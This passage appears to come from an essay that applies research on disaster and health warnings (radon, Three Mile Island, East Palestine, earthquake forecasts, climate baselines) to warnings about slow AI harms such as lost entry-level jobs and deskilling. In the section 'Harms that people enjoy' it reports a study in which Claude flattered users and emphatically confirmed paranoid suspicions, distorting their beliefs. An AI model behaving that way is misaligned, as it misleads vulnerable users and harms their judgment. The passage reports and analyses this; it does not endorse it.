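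People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than that week used to be, but after more than five years of similar cold they no longer found it remarkable. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Unusually hot, humid weather stopped being remarkable even sooner, although the estimates for heat are less precise.

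Extreme temperatures still bothered people after they stopped mentioning them. To check whether people had gone quiet because they had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures lowered people's mood, and this effect showed no sign of fading even after five to ten years.

The researchers also applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions. In these projections, the United States becomes much hotter over this century relative to a fixed period, but a typical year is only slightly warm compared with what people would be used to by then, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal.

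A Twitter post shows what someone found worth mentioning, not what they believe or would vote for. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. Still, the result supports the model's main prediction that people can stop noticing a change that continues to harm them.

Presentation also affects how serious a slow change seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends in the two kinds of graph were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperature graph rated the effect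 of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. Those who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more than those who saw the temperature graph did. With records from real lakes, the difference in ratings of the effect was slightly larger, 6.7 against 7.8.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers had built the graphs to change at a constant rate, but 73% of people who saw the lake graph thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. A slow trend in temperature is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between years, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by a run of ice-free ones looks like a sudden change.

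The same method could make a change in hiring easier to see. A newspaper could list whether local accountancy firms took on a beginner in each year, instead of reporting that beginners' share of the firms' jobs has fallen slightly every year. If the findings about lakes apply to jobs, readers of the list should think the change more serious, even if the trend is equally strong in both versions.

People could be misled, because part of the effect comes from seeing a sudden shift that never happened. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible. They tested people in a single sitting and did not measure behavior, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or leads to action.

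### Whether experience changes people's minds

People may not change their minds even when a slow hazard affects them directly. Researchers have looked many times for an effect of direct experience on people's views of climate change, and reviews describe it as weak and inconsistent. People who say they have experienced unusual weather are usually more worried about the climate, but people who are already worried are also more likely to think the weather has been unusual. The link is less reliable when researchers use weather records instead of asking people.

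Gärtner and Schoen (2021) followed up to 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019 and compared their answers with data from 514 weather stations. Unusual or extreme local weather did not affect their awareness of climate change as a political problem. In an American survey of about 1,600 people, reported in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, those who had lived through more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that heat had become worse. They were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change, so people can evidently notice an effect without connecting it to its cause.

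Public support for action on a slow-onset risk may depend on whether people connect the harms they see to that risk. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how many people in each country had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policies. Exposure to wildfires and heavy rain did, but in opposite directions, and neither result held up in further checks. People who believed that climate change had made extreme weather worse in their country supported the policies more.

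Cologna and colleagues knew people's locations only by country, so they could not tell who had personally been through a flood or a fire. The causation could also run the other way, if people who favour climate policies are more likely to blame climate change for bad weather.

These climate findings suggest that people harmed by a slow change from AI will not necessarily support action on it. If two graduates have each had forty job applications rejected, and one blames AI while the other blames the economy, the first should be more willing to support limits on AI. Across many graduates, what they blame should predict their support much better than how many rejections they have had. If the number of rejections predicted support equally well whatever people blamed, the climate findings would not carry over to AI.

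### Young people's jobs

Falling employment among young people is a good test case because it is one of the few possible slow-onset AI harms that researchers measure regularly. It also shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a harm has begun.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month and ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose.

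The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing their jobs, which makes it hard for those affected to notice. A dismissed worker knows the date and can ask for the reason, but people who would have applied for a job never learn that a firm decided not to advertise it. Those who apply elsewhere and fail cannot tell whether AI had anything to do with it.

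Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But it has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

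The Canadian evidence is more reassuring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. According to a summary on redim.ca, the number of coders under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew, which is closer to the American pattern. But young Canadians have also had trouble finding work that a language model can't do. CSLS (2026), a report on the country's youth labour market, found that vacancies had fallen more sharply in entry-level work such as stocking shelves than elsewhere in the economy.

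France's national statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment fell over the previous two years in the sectors most exposed to AI, especially computer programming, even as the output of programming firms grew. It thinks the change is likely to affect young people entering the labour market. DG Trésor considers AI's overall effect on employment still uncertain.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Neither the American nor the Canadian figures show a large fall in total employment, and both show some sign of trouble for young programmers. The researchers disagree mainly about how widespread the trouble is and how much of it AI caused. In Glantz's terms, they are near the second threshold, where people agree that something has changed but dispute whether it is the problem some of them fear.

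An honest warning about young people's jobs therefore has to include a lot of doubt. If experts can't say how much of the change is due to AI, people will probably decide for themselves, and the climate research suggests their existing opinions will influence their conclusions.

### Whether AI changes too fast for this to happen

The baseline effect depends on how fast the harm grows, and harm can build up slowly even when a technology advances quickly. AI may change too quickly for people to get used to it. On one software engineering test that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI's score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms and found that by early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. These figures describe the technology and its use, so they don't show how fast the harm is growing.

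In the model, people can still become alarmed in two cases. In the first, the harm grows so fast that even a few years of it are alarming, which means that *r* × *T* is large. In the second, the harm accelerates. Suppose the real change after *t* years is 0.1 × *t*², so that each year is worse than the one before. With a lag of five years, the felt change is 7.5 after ten years and 27.5 after thirty. It no longer levels off, but it still falls further behind the real change, which reaches 90 after thirty years.

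The American figures on young workers give a rough estimate of *r*. The gap reached 19% after three years and seven months, an average of about 5 percentage points a year. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by about 4 points over the next eleven months. The gap is growing fast, but its growth shows no sign of accelerating.

If people's sense of a normal job market lags by five years, as it roughly does for weather, their baseline hasn't begun to move and they should still feel the whole change. This may help explain why the subject gets so much attention. If the gap kept widening by 5 points a year, it would reach 40% by late 2030, but the felt gap would have levelled off at about 25%. Researchers could test this by counting how often people discuss graduate jobs online, as Moore and colleagues did with the weather. If the model holds for jobs, discussion will stop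 growing from about 2028 even if the gap keeps widening.

The five-year lag is a guess, however, because most people look for a first job only once, whereas they live through a winter every year. A student probably learns what to expect from friends who graduated a year or two before her. With a two-year lag, she would feel a gap of only about 10%, while her parents, who remember a much earlier job market, might feel the full change. Surveys could also test this by asking both generations how much harder it has become to find a first job.

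People can also compare themselves with one another. A programmer who can't find work may know a nurse of the same age who had no difficulty, which doesn't depend on remembering 2022. This comparison would fail if AI affected most occupations at once, because few unaffected people would be left to compare with.

None of these calculations is possible for gradual disempowerment, because nobody has a yearly measure of how much influence people have lost.

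## Hazards that people cannot see or feel

People cannot perceive some hazards even at the start, unlike slow changes that they could perceive at first and then grew used to. Radiation and some toxic chemicals give no environmental cue and can injure someone who feels well at the time. Some harms from AI may be just as hard for the people affected to perceive, and a few may even be enjoyable.

### Relying on messages and on other people

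Ana, the householder in the flood example, believed the warning once she saw water running over a bridge she knew. Suppose a factory upstream had leaked a colourless, odourless gas instead. She would get the same kind of message on her phone, but she would have to take somebody's word on the PADM's first two questions, whether the threat is real and whether she needs to protect herself, because nothing she could see would help her answer them. She would also need more advice about what to do, since common sense is little help against a danger she can't locate. After leaving, she wouldn't be able to tell for herself whether she had gone far enough or when it was safe to go home.

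Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, advise officials to give a physical description of a hazard that people cannot see or feel. For example, people who know that radioactive material would drift downwind like a cloud can understand why they should keep their car windows closed as they drive away.

Other people's behaviour also becomes a poorer guide. When Ana's neighbours loaded their car, it was useful evidence because they had learned something she hadn't. If nobody on the street can sense the gas, the neighbours may be reacting to the message she has already read, or to one another, so ten families packing their cars might be hardly better evidence than one.

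Mileti and Peek maintain that people respond to warnings in much the same way whatever the hazard. They accept that surroundings matter, because on a sunny day it is harder to convince people that a flood is coming. Officials always have this problem when the hazard is invisible.

### The radon experiments

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in the soil decays, and it can build up inside houses. It is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. In the 1990s, estimates of its annual death toll among Americans ranged from 7,000 to 30,000. People cannot perceive radon and it does harm slowly, which makes it one of the best available comparisons for AI harms that people don't notice. An important difference is that anyone can measure radon at home with a cheap kit, which is not true of most of those AI harms.

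The psychologist Neil Weinstein developed the seven-stage precaution adoption process model to explain how people come to protect themselves against hazards like this. People start out unaware of a precaution, then hear of it without giving it much thought, and then try to decide whether to take it. Some decide against it, while others decide to take it, later do so, and keep it up if it needs repeating. Unlike Mileti and Sorensen's sequence, the model has a separate stage for people who know about a precaution but have never considered taking it. Its main claim is that people need different things at different stages, so a message that helps one person may be useless to another.

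Weinstein, Sandman and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, tested this claim in Columbus, Ohio, where at least 64% of homes had radon above the level at which the federal government recommends action. The city had held a radon campaign eight years earlier. Among the homeowners who met the study's basic criteria, 96% had heard of radon but only 29% had tested for it.

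Volunteers who hadn't yet tested began by watching a short video of basic facts. The researchers kept those who were then undecided about testing or had decided to test, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received a five-minute video about the high risk in Columbus, with pictures of affected local houses. Another received a five-minute video on how to buy and use a test kit, and an order form for kits that cost as little as $7. A third group received both, and the control group received neither. Interviewers phoned nine or ten weeks later to ask what people had done. The final analysis included 1,897 people.

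| Outcome | Neither | Risk video | How-to video and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided people who decided to test or ordered a test | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided people who ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| People already planning to test who ordered one | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video more than doubled the share of undecided people who moved closer to testing, but on its own it did not make them more likely to order a test. Among people who already planned to test, the how-to video and order form quadrupled orders, and adding the risk video made no clear difference. In earlier radon experiments, making the test easier to get had also increased orders, while messages about risk had not.

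The multiplication used earlier for an imaginary flood can also be tried on real figures from this experiment. Of the undecided people who received only the how-to material, 36.4% advanced at least one stage. Of the people already planning to test who received the same material, 32.5% ordered a kit. If the two steps are independent, the share of undecided people who complete both should be 0.364 × 0.325, or 11.8%. The actual figure was 10.1%. For people who received both videos, the same calculation gives 19.5%, and the actual figure was 18.7%. The calculation works well here because the researchers knew which stage each person started from.

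People can evidently believe that their own home is an exception to a risk warning even when they have no evidence of their own against it. A video told viewers that 73% of local homes had high radon levels, but on average they put the chance for their own home at 54%. They also raised their estimates of their neighbours' risk more than their estimates of their own.

These results come from favourable conditions. Weinstein and colleagues left out anyone who had decided against testing and asked participants to watch each video twice, and 77% of the participants were college graduates. A radon test is also easier than most precautions because people need to do it only once. The researchers claim to have shown that different messages helped people at different points, but not to have proved that distinct stages exist.

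A similar experiment on AI could warn some office workers that they may be losing their writing skills, and give others a ready-made twenty-minute writing test to do without AI. The radon results suggest that the warning will make more undecided people intend to check their skills, but few will check unless they also receive the test. If the warning alone greatly increased the number of people who checked, that would count against this prediction.

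### Three Mile Island and dread

Most people in Columbus had neglected a real hazard that they couldn't perceive, but many people near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania left without being advised to after the accident there in March 1979. The governor had advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. Mileti and Peek report that more than ten times that many people left, and that 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

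People can leave without official advice for reasons other than panic. If officials contradict one another about a hazard a family can't check for itself, staying with relatives for a few days may seem an easy precaution. People who knew someone at Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, were more likely to stay. They may have relied on that person for information they couldn't get with their own senses, but they may also have trusted the company more to begin with.

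Conflicting messages often keep people searching for information when they should be acting, but the 83% figure suggests that such messages can also lead people to act when officials think they needn't. The figure doesn't prove that confusion made people leave, because it covers only those who left, and those who stayed had presumably heard many of the same contradictions.

Radon and a damaged reactor both expose people to radiation, so invisibility alone can't explain why people responded to them so differently. Part of the explanation may be the difference between dread and unknown risk. In research by Paul Slovic and others on how people judge technologies, a risk inspires dread if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to kill. A risk is unknown if people can't observe it, its effects are delayed, or it is new to them and to science. A reactor accident scores highly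 on both. Radon is invisible and slow to cause harm, but it is natural, and it kills people one at a time in houses they chose to live in.

Lindell and Perry accept that dread and unknown risk help explain how people respond to a broad range of technologies, but they are less sure how these qualities affect responses to an imminent environmental threat. Three Mile Island was also an emergency with hourly news, whereas people could always put off dealing with radon, so dread may account for only part of the contrast.

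People probably dread an AI system that escapes human control much more than one that slowly wears away their skills. Skill loss is hard to observe and its effects are delayed, but it comes from a familiar product that people choose to use. If dread matters, more people should give up AI when experts publicly disagree about loss of control than when they disagree about skill loss. An experiment could show people one dispute or the other and record how much they use AI over the following month. Equal reductions in use would suggest that dread makes little difference.

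Anyone who warns about AI should therefore try to prevent both neglect and overreaction. Mileti and Peek recommend explaining who is at risk, who is not, and why. For example, a warning about lost skills could say that someone who uses AI to translate a menu has little to worry about, but a trainee translator who uses it for every assignment may have a problem.

### Tests that settled little in East Palestine

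A test can replace a missing cue only if people can get, understand and trust it. In February 2023, a freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other hazardous chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, the agencies in charge burned the remaining vinyl chloride because they feared an explosion. Residents then had to decide whether their homes were safe, with little official guidance about wells, indoor air or how long the danger would last.

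For *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?*, Toland, Whelton and colleagues surveyed people in the area about six months later. They received 259 valid responses, 181 of them complete enough for the main analysis. Half of the respondents had asked for tests of their air, water or soil, but only 62% of those who asked got them. Of the people who received results, 73% found them hard to understand and 75% didn't trust their accuracy. A radon kit gives a homeowner a number to compare with a recommended limit, but for many of the chemicals in East Palestine there was no such limit, or nobody knew to look for them.

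Most respondents had noticed a new smell at home, and nearly a fifth had found soot or ash, but these environmental cues explained little of what people did. Soot had only a weak statistical link with asking for tests and with using air purifiers or changing air filters, and smell had no clear link with any of the actions. People were more likely to ask for tests if they thought the official response was unfair or if someone had told them that their home might be contaminated. Toland and colleagues count being told about contamination as an environmental cue, but it is a message, so their results support the role of messages more strongly than their classification implies.

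People who took part in community meetings were more likely to use purifiers or change filters. Respondents were more likely to move away, or try to, if they had heard that staying at home was unsafe or thought that officials had communicated badly. Of those who had received a warning about their home, their water or evacuation, 83% took at least one of the actions studied, but so did about 64% of those who had received none.

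A single survey makes it hard to tell whether a sense of unfairness led people to request tests or came afterward. Someone who asks for a test and never gets it may conclude that the response was unfair. The respondents were volunteers, and the sample was small for an analysis that began with more than twenty possible explanations. The survey is therefore better evidence of how badly testing went than of why each household acted.

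AI companies or governments could repeat the mistakes made in East Palestine if they tested people's reliance on AI. A score of 61 out of 100 means little to someone who doesn't know what score should worry her, and she may not trust it if it comes from the company that sells her the AI. People will probably do more with a result that shows something they recognise, such as how many errors they missed in a document they checked without help.

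### Changing behaviour without changing beliefs

People may also act without feeling threatened. *The influence of environmental cues on behavioral response*, the COVID-19 study mentioned earlier, used three online surveys of New York State residents, in October 2020, January 2021 and May to June 2021. The researchers asked about signs that required masks or social distancing, and about hand-sanitiser stations. According to the PADM, these cues should make people more careful by making infection seem more likely or more serious. The study reports that people who encountered the cues did behave more cautiously, but not because the cues had increased their sense of threat.

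The simplest explanation is that people often use a sanitiser dispenser because it is in front of them. People may also obey a sign requiring masks to avoid an argument at the door. The evidence is correlational and comes from questionnaires, and careful people may be more likely to notice the signs or visit places that have them. Even so, the result is an important reason to doubt that protective action must always begin with belief in the danger.

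The same could be true of AI. A writing program might prompt users to write their own first draft before it offers to improve it, and some would write one just because of the prompt. If the pandemic finding applies, they would do more unaided writing without becoming more worried about their skills. That would be useful to an employer who wants to preserve those skills. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because much of the protection depends on political action, and a prompt in a word processor is unlikely to lead people to vote for limits on AI.

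### Lost skill and imagined speed

Colonoscopy offers an example of an AI harm that the affected person may be unable to detect. During the procedure, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. If the doctor misses an adenoma, she sees what looks like a healthy bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

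The 19 doctors each performed about 42 of these colonoscopies on average before AI arrived and 34 after. With so few patients, an individual doctor's detection rate would typically change by about 10 percentage points between the two periods by chance alone, so even a doctor who kept careful records would have had no good way to notice a fall of 6 points. The researchers could detect it only by combining all the doctors' results.

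The study could not show for certain that using AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods without a group of similar doctors who never had the AI. Differences in patients or working conditions could have contributed. The doctors were experienced, so the findings may not apply to people who learn the procedure with AI from the start. The study is still some of the most direct evidence that people may lose a skill through using AI without being able to tell.

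People can also misjudge how AI affects them as they work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

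Tasks took 19% longer with AI on average, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by about 20%. They were wrong about whether AI was speeding up or slowing down their own work, in a job they knew well. That makes the trial relevant here, although slower work isn't itself a slow-onset harm. Nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so a developer has to compare the time she spent with a guess about how long the task would have taken without AI.

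The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and that 47 new participants were about 4% faster, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

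This reluctance matters for detecting lost skills as well as for measuring speed. The Polish researchers could see a decline because doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI. If people come to dislike working without AI so much that they stop doing it, they also stop producing evidence of whether they still can.

It is less clear whether people still misjudge the benefit as badly as they did in 2025. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR did not measure the respondents' actual speed, so it could not check these answers. Its own employees reported the smallest increases in the value of their work. METR suspects that they gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. If knowing about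 the trial did help, warnings could teach people to distrust their impressions of AI even when they have no better evidence.

More recent measurements don't resolve this question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly gave participants one of two Claude models for an eight-hour programming task. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is strong evidence of progress between models, but it doesn't compare how fast people felt they were working with how fast they would have worked without AI.

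### Harms that people enjoy

Unlike radon, which people cannot feel, a harmful conversation with AI can feel good. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that flattering agreement was the most common way an exchange could distort a user's beliefs. In severe cases, users who suspected that relatives or government agents were following them would ask for Claude's opinion, receive emphatic confirmation and return with more elaborate suspicions. These users were usually looking for agreement, so to them the conversation was going well.

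The main sample covered one week in December 2025. The researchers used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and a more capable one to rate the rest for potential harm on a four-level scale from none to severe. They also found signs that harm had occurred. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs of harm from distorted beliefs, such as a user acting on a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against his or her own values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

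The favourable ratings mentioned earlier come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who appeared to have acted against their own values gave much lower ones.

One possible reason is that other people respond to what a person does. A man who sends his girlfriend an AI-written message soon learns how she takes it, but a man who wrongly believes that his colleagues are plotting against him may find confirmation in everything they do. However, the difference in ratings is partly due to the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's own expressions of regret, so those users' dissatisfaction is unsurprising.

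The user ratings have other limits. Users choose whether to leave one, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. The rates of harm are also uncertain. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a conversation a week later and never told Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack but also has an interest in the results.

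### When people see no reason to check

Older models of warning response assume that people who are unsure about a hazard will look for more information and can eventually get an answer. This assumption still works for radon, because homeowners can buy a test kit. It worked badly in East Palestine, where people searched but couldn't get a usable answer.

When people enjoy using an AI that harms them, the problem is different, because they may never feel unsure about whether the threat is real. If Ana's writing has become worse because AI drafts all her reports, the reports still look good and her manager is still happy. When she hears a warning about lost skills, she quickly decides the threat isn't real and gets on with her work. Warning researchers usually worry that people will spend too long checking, but here they may not check at all.

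Experimenters could test whether enjoyment keeps people from looking into an AI harm by warning them about two equally serious harms. One would usually annoy users, such as confident wrong answers about train times, and the other would be something they tend to enjoy, such as flattering advice about a relationship. If enjoyment is a large obstacle, people should be much less likely to look for more information about the flattering advice, and those who like their AI most should be the least likely. If people looked into both harms equally often, enjoyment would be a smaller obstacle than it appears.

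The models still work for some AI harms. An exam without a computer, a job interview or a day when the AI is unavailable can show someone what she can no longer do, and regular measurements might serve the same purpose. But people who heed a warning will often be unable to tell whether doing so helped. A homeowner who fixes a radon problem can test again and see a lower reading, whereas someone who starts writing her own reports again may notice only that they take longer. Without evidence of improvement, she will probably go back to using AI within a few months. A follow-up survey could measure how many people do.

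## Confirming the warning

In the flood example, Ana spent 55 minutes finding out whether the warning was right and what to do about it. This is called milling, and according to the National Academies, people do it whatever the hazard, the sender or the technology used to send the warning. They do it even when they seem to have no time. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile. UGA College of Public Health's *Don't panic* reports that most residents who later answered a survey had looked for more information instead of taking shelter at once.

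### Whom people ask

In *People's Reactions to Emergency Warnings*, a talk to dam-safety officials, Quarantelli (1984) explains why people seldom act as soon as they receive a warning. Most are with others at the time, or can quickly reach them, and they work out together what the warning means. A person is more likely to believe it if the others seem to take it seriously. If they doubt it, she may look for more information, but more often she decides that the warning is wrong or doesn't apply to her, so checking with others can also lead her not to act.

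People give more weight to someone they know than to a stranger, and more to a person than to an impersonal source. Broadcasts are good at alerting people to a possible problem but rarely get them to act. Quarantelli adds that people are more likely to seek confirmation if a hazard is unfamiliar. His conclusions come from research in more than a dozen countries, but his short talk includes few figures.

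If people respond to warnings about AI as they do to flood warnings, they will want a lot of confirmation and will mostly seek it from people who know little about the risk. A neighbour may know how high the river rose last time, but she probably has no special knowledge of how AI will affect accountancy. Some people will presumably ask chatbots made by companies with an interest in the answer.

### What shortens the checking

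People have less to find out when a warning already answers their questions. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) tested this with mobile phone alerts containing different amounts of information. Participants were asked whether they understood and believed the warning, whether they thought it applied to them, what they would decide and how much checking they intended to do. Longer messages made people less inclined to search for more information or confirm what they had read. The researchers conclude that longer messages would shorten the delay before people act, but they measured intentions, and people who intend to act at once may still check with others first.

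Extra words presumably help only if they contain what people want to know. The National Academies list five things a warning should cover. Both warnings in the table are invented.

| Content | Warning of a flood | Warning of lost skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and consequences | Water a metre deep in ground-floor rooms | Trainees who can't spot a bad translation |
| Who is at risk | Everyone on Mill Lane and Weir Street | Trainees who use AI for every assignment |
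| Time | By 8:00 this evening | Unknown, perhaps a year or two |
| Guidance | Leave by the hill road | Do one assignment a week without AI |
| Source | The river authority | A professional body that has tested trainees |

The timing of the harm is the hardest part of a warning to state honestly. The National Academies cite advice that officials should sound certain even when some of the facts are ambiguous, especially about what people should do. Anyone who followed that advice strictly when warning about AI would have to pretend to know things that nobody knows. But officials can firmly recommend an action while admitting that the forecast is uncertain. For example, doing one assignment a week without AI is an easy precaution for a trainee, whether skills fade in one year or five.

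In a 2011 review in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Journal of Hazard Mitigation and Risk Assessment*, Mileti and three colleagues conclude that seeing what others have done to prepare motivates people more than being told to prepare. The review covers decades of research on how Americans prepare for earthquakes, terrorism and other hazards. Consistent messages from many sources also help, as they do in emergencies.

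Precautions against AI risks are mostly invisible, however. People can see a neighbour's sandbags, but they can't see that a colleague wrote a report without AI or saved money in case she loses her job. They can often see her using AI, which suggests there is nothing to worry about. An employer could make the precautions visible by announcing how many people in each team had done a task without AI that month. If the earthquake research applies to AI, the announcement should get more people to join in than another memo about the risk would.

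### When searching leads to action

Researchers have studied two public warnings about earthquakes that might be years away. The earthquakes would be sudden, but the warnings gave people no date to prepare for, which makes them useful comparisons for warnings about AI.

In April 1985, the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast a moderate earthquake near Parkfield, California, with a probability of more than 90% by 1993. California's emergency office posted a brochure to more than 122,000 households. Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990), in *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, surveyed three of the towns that received it. In each town, about three-quarters of respondents had looked for more information and about half had done something to prepare. They had mostly chosen quick jobs, and fewer than half in any town could accurately recall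 any given detail of the forecast. (The earthquake came in 2004.)

People did more to prepare if they remembered consistent messages, specific advice and a variety of sources, including official ones, and if their friends and neighbours had prepared. Age, income and education made no difference. People typically read the brochure, heard the same thing elsewhere and talked it over, and acted only once they had formed their own view of the risk. Mileti and colleagues think people may need to feel that taking precautions was their own idea. In a further analysis of the data, Mileti and Fitzpatrick (1992) found that a sense of risk affected what people did only indirectly, by leading them to search for information. The order of events is less certain than this suggests, because people who had already taken a precaution, such as strapping down a water heater, may be more likely to remember the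 advice to do it.

The second warning reached far more people. After the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area in October 1989, scientists put the chance of another large one within 30 years at 67%. On 9 September 1990, local newspapers carried a 24-page insert that explained the forecast and how to prepare. Teton Tectonics' *Earthquake Hazards Reduction*, written by the insert's author, gives the print run as 3.3 million copies, distributed in 41 newspapers. To measure the insert's effect, Mileti mailed questionnaires to 1,309 households in eight counties and got 806 usable replies (*Bay Area Project Citizen Survey, 1992*).

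According to a summary by Mileti and Peek in *Understanding Individual and Social Characteristics in the Promotion of Household Disaster Preparedness*, readers consistently looked for more information to validate what they had heard. Many said they had acted after reading the insert, partly because it described specific steps and partly because it reinforced what they already knew. In *The Role of Searching in Shaping Reactions to Earthquake Risk Information*, Mileti and Darlington (1997) found that people's motives and social position had little to do with their response. In their account, new information makes a situation ambiguous, so people search to resolve the ambiguity, form their own picture of what is going on, and act on it. They say researchers still need to work out how different kinds of information produce this effect.

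Wood and colleagues wanted people to search less and the earthquake researchers wanted them to search more, but both can be right because the time available differs. Spending an hour confirming a flood warning can be fatal, while a month of reading does little harm if the earthquake may be decades away. People who warn about slow-onset AI risks should therefore try to get people talking and reading, but they then have to worry about whether this ever leads to action.

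The Bay Area warning had two advantages that a warning about AI would lack. Its readers had been through a destructive earthquake less than a year before, and scientists had agreed on a single figure.

### Checking without a deadline

In a flood, rising water eventually confirms the warning. A slow hazard may never provide that confirmation, and every uneventful day makes people feel safer. Quarantelli left droughts, famines and long-range earthquake predictions out of his talk because researchers had found that people are less likely to notice, believe and act on such warnings.

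Disagreement between experts makes the checking longer, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose a worker will act on a warning once the sources that confirm it outnumber those that contradict it by two. She consults them one at a time, each is independent of the others, and a share *p* of them confirm the warning. If *p* is more than a half:

average number of sources she needs = 2 ÷ (2*p* − 1)

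| Share of sources that confirm the warning | Average number she needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 55% | 20 |
| 50% | No finite average |

A little disagreement among the experts hardly matters, but when they are almost evenly divided, she could be reading for years. Nobody counts this exactly, and most people would get bored. If she also drops the subject when the contradictions lead by two, an even split means she needs only four sources on average, but she is as likely to drop the subject as to act, depending on whom she happens to ask.

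The model also shows why independent sources matter. Five articles based on one interview with a chief executive look like five confirmations, but they amount to one. Readers who miss this will stop looking for confirmation too early.

Experts can't solve the problem by keeping their disagreements private. Mileti and Peek warn that inconsistent information lets people discount some or all of it, but they also describe a prediction that credible scientists were slow to contradict. Iben Browning, a scientist but not an earth scientist, predicted a large earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States for 3 December 1990. Many people, who had never learned enough about earthquakes to question the prediction, believed him and acted on it. Once credible scientists did contradict him, the episode became a good opportunity to teach people about earthquakes.

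Experts who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what people should do. After the Loma Prieta earthquake, Californian agencies, schools and media outlets met to agree on the same wording for what to do during shaking, "Drop, Cover, and Hold". People who disagree about how much AI has reduced entry-level hiring could similarly agree that governments should publish monthly hiring figures.

### Developers as a source of warnings

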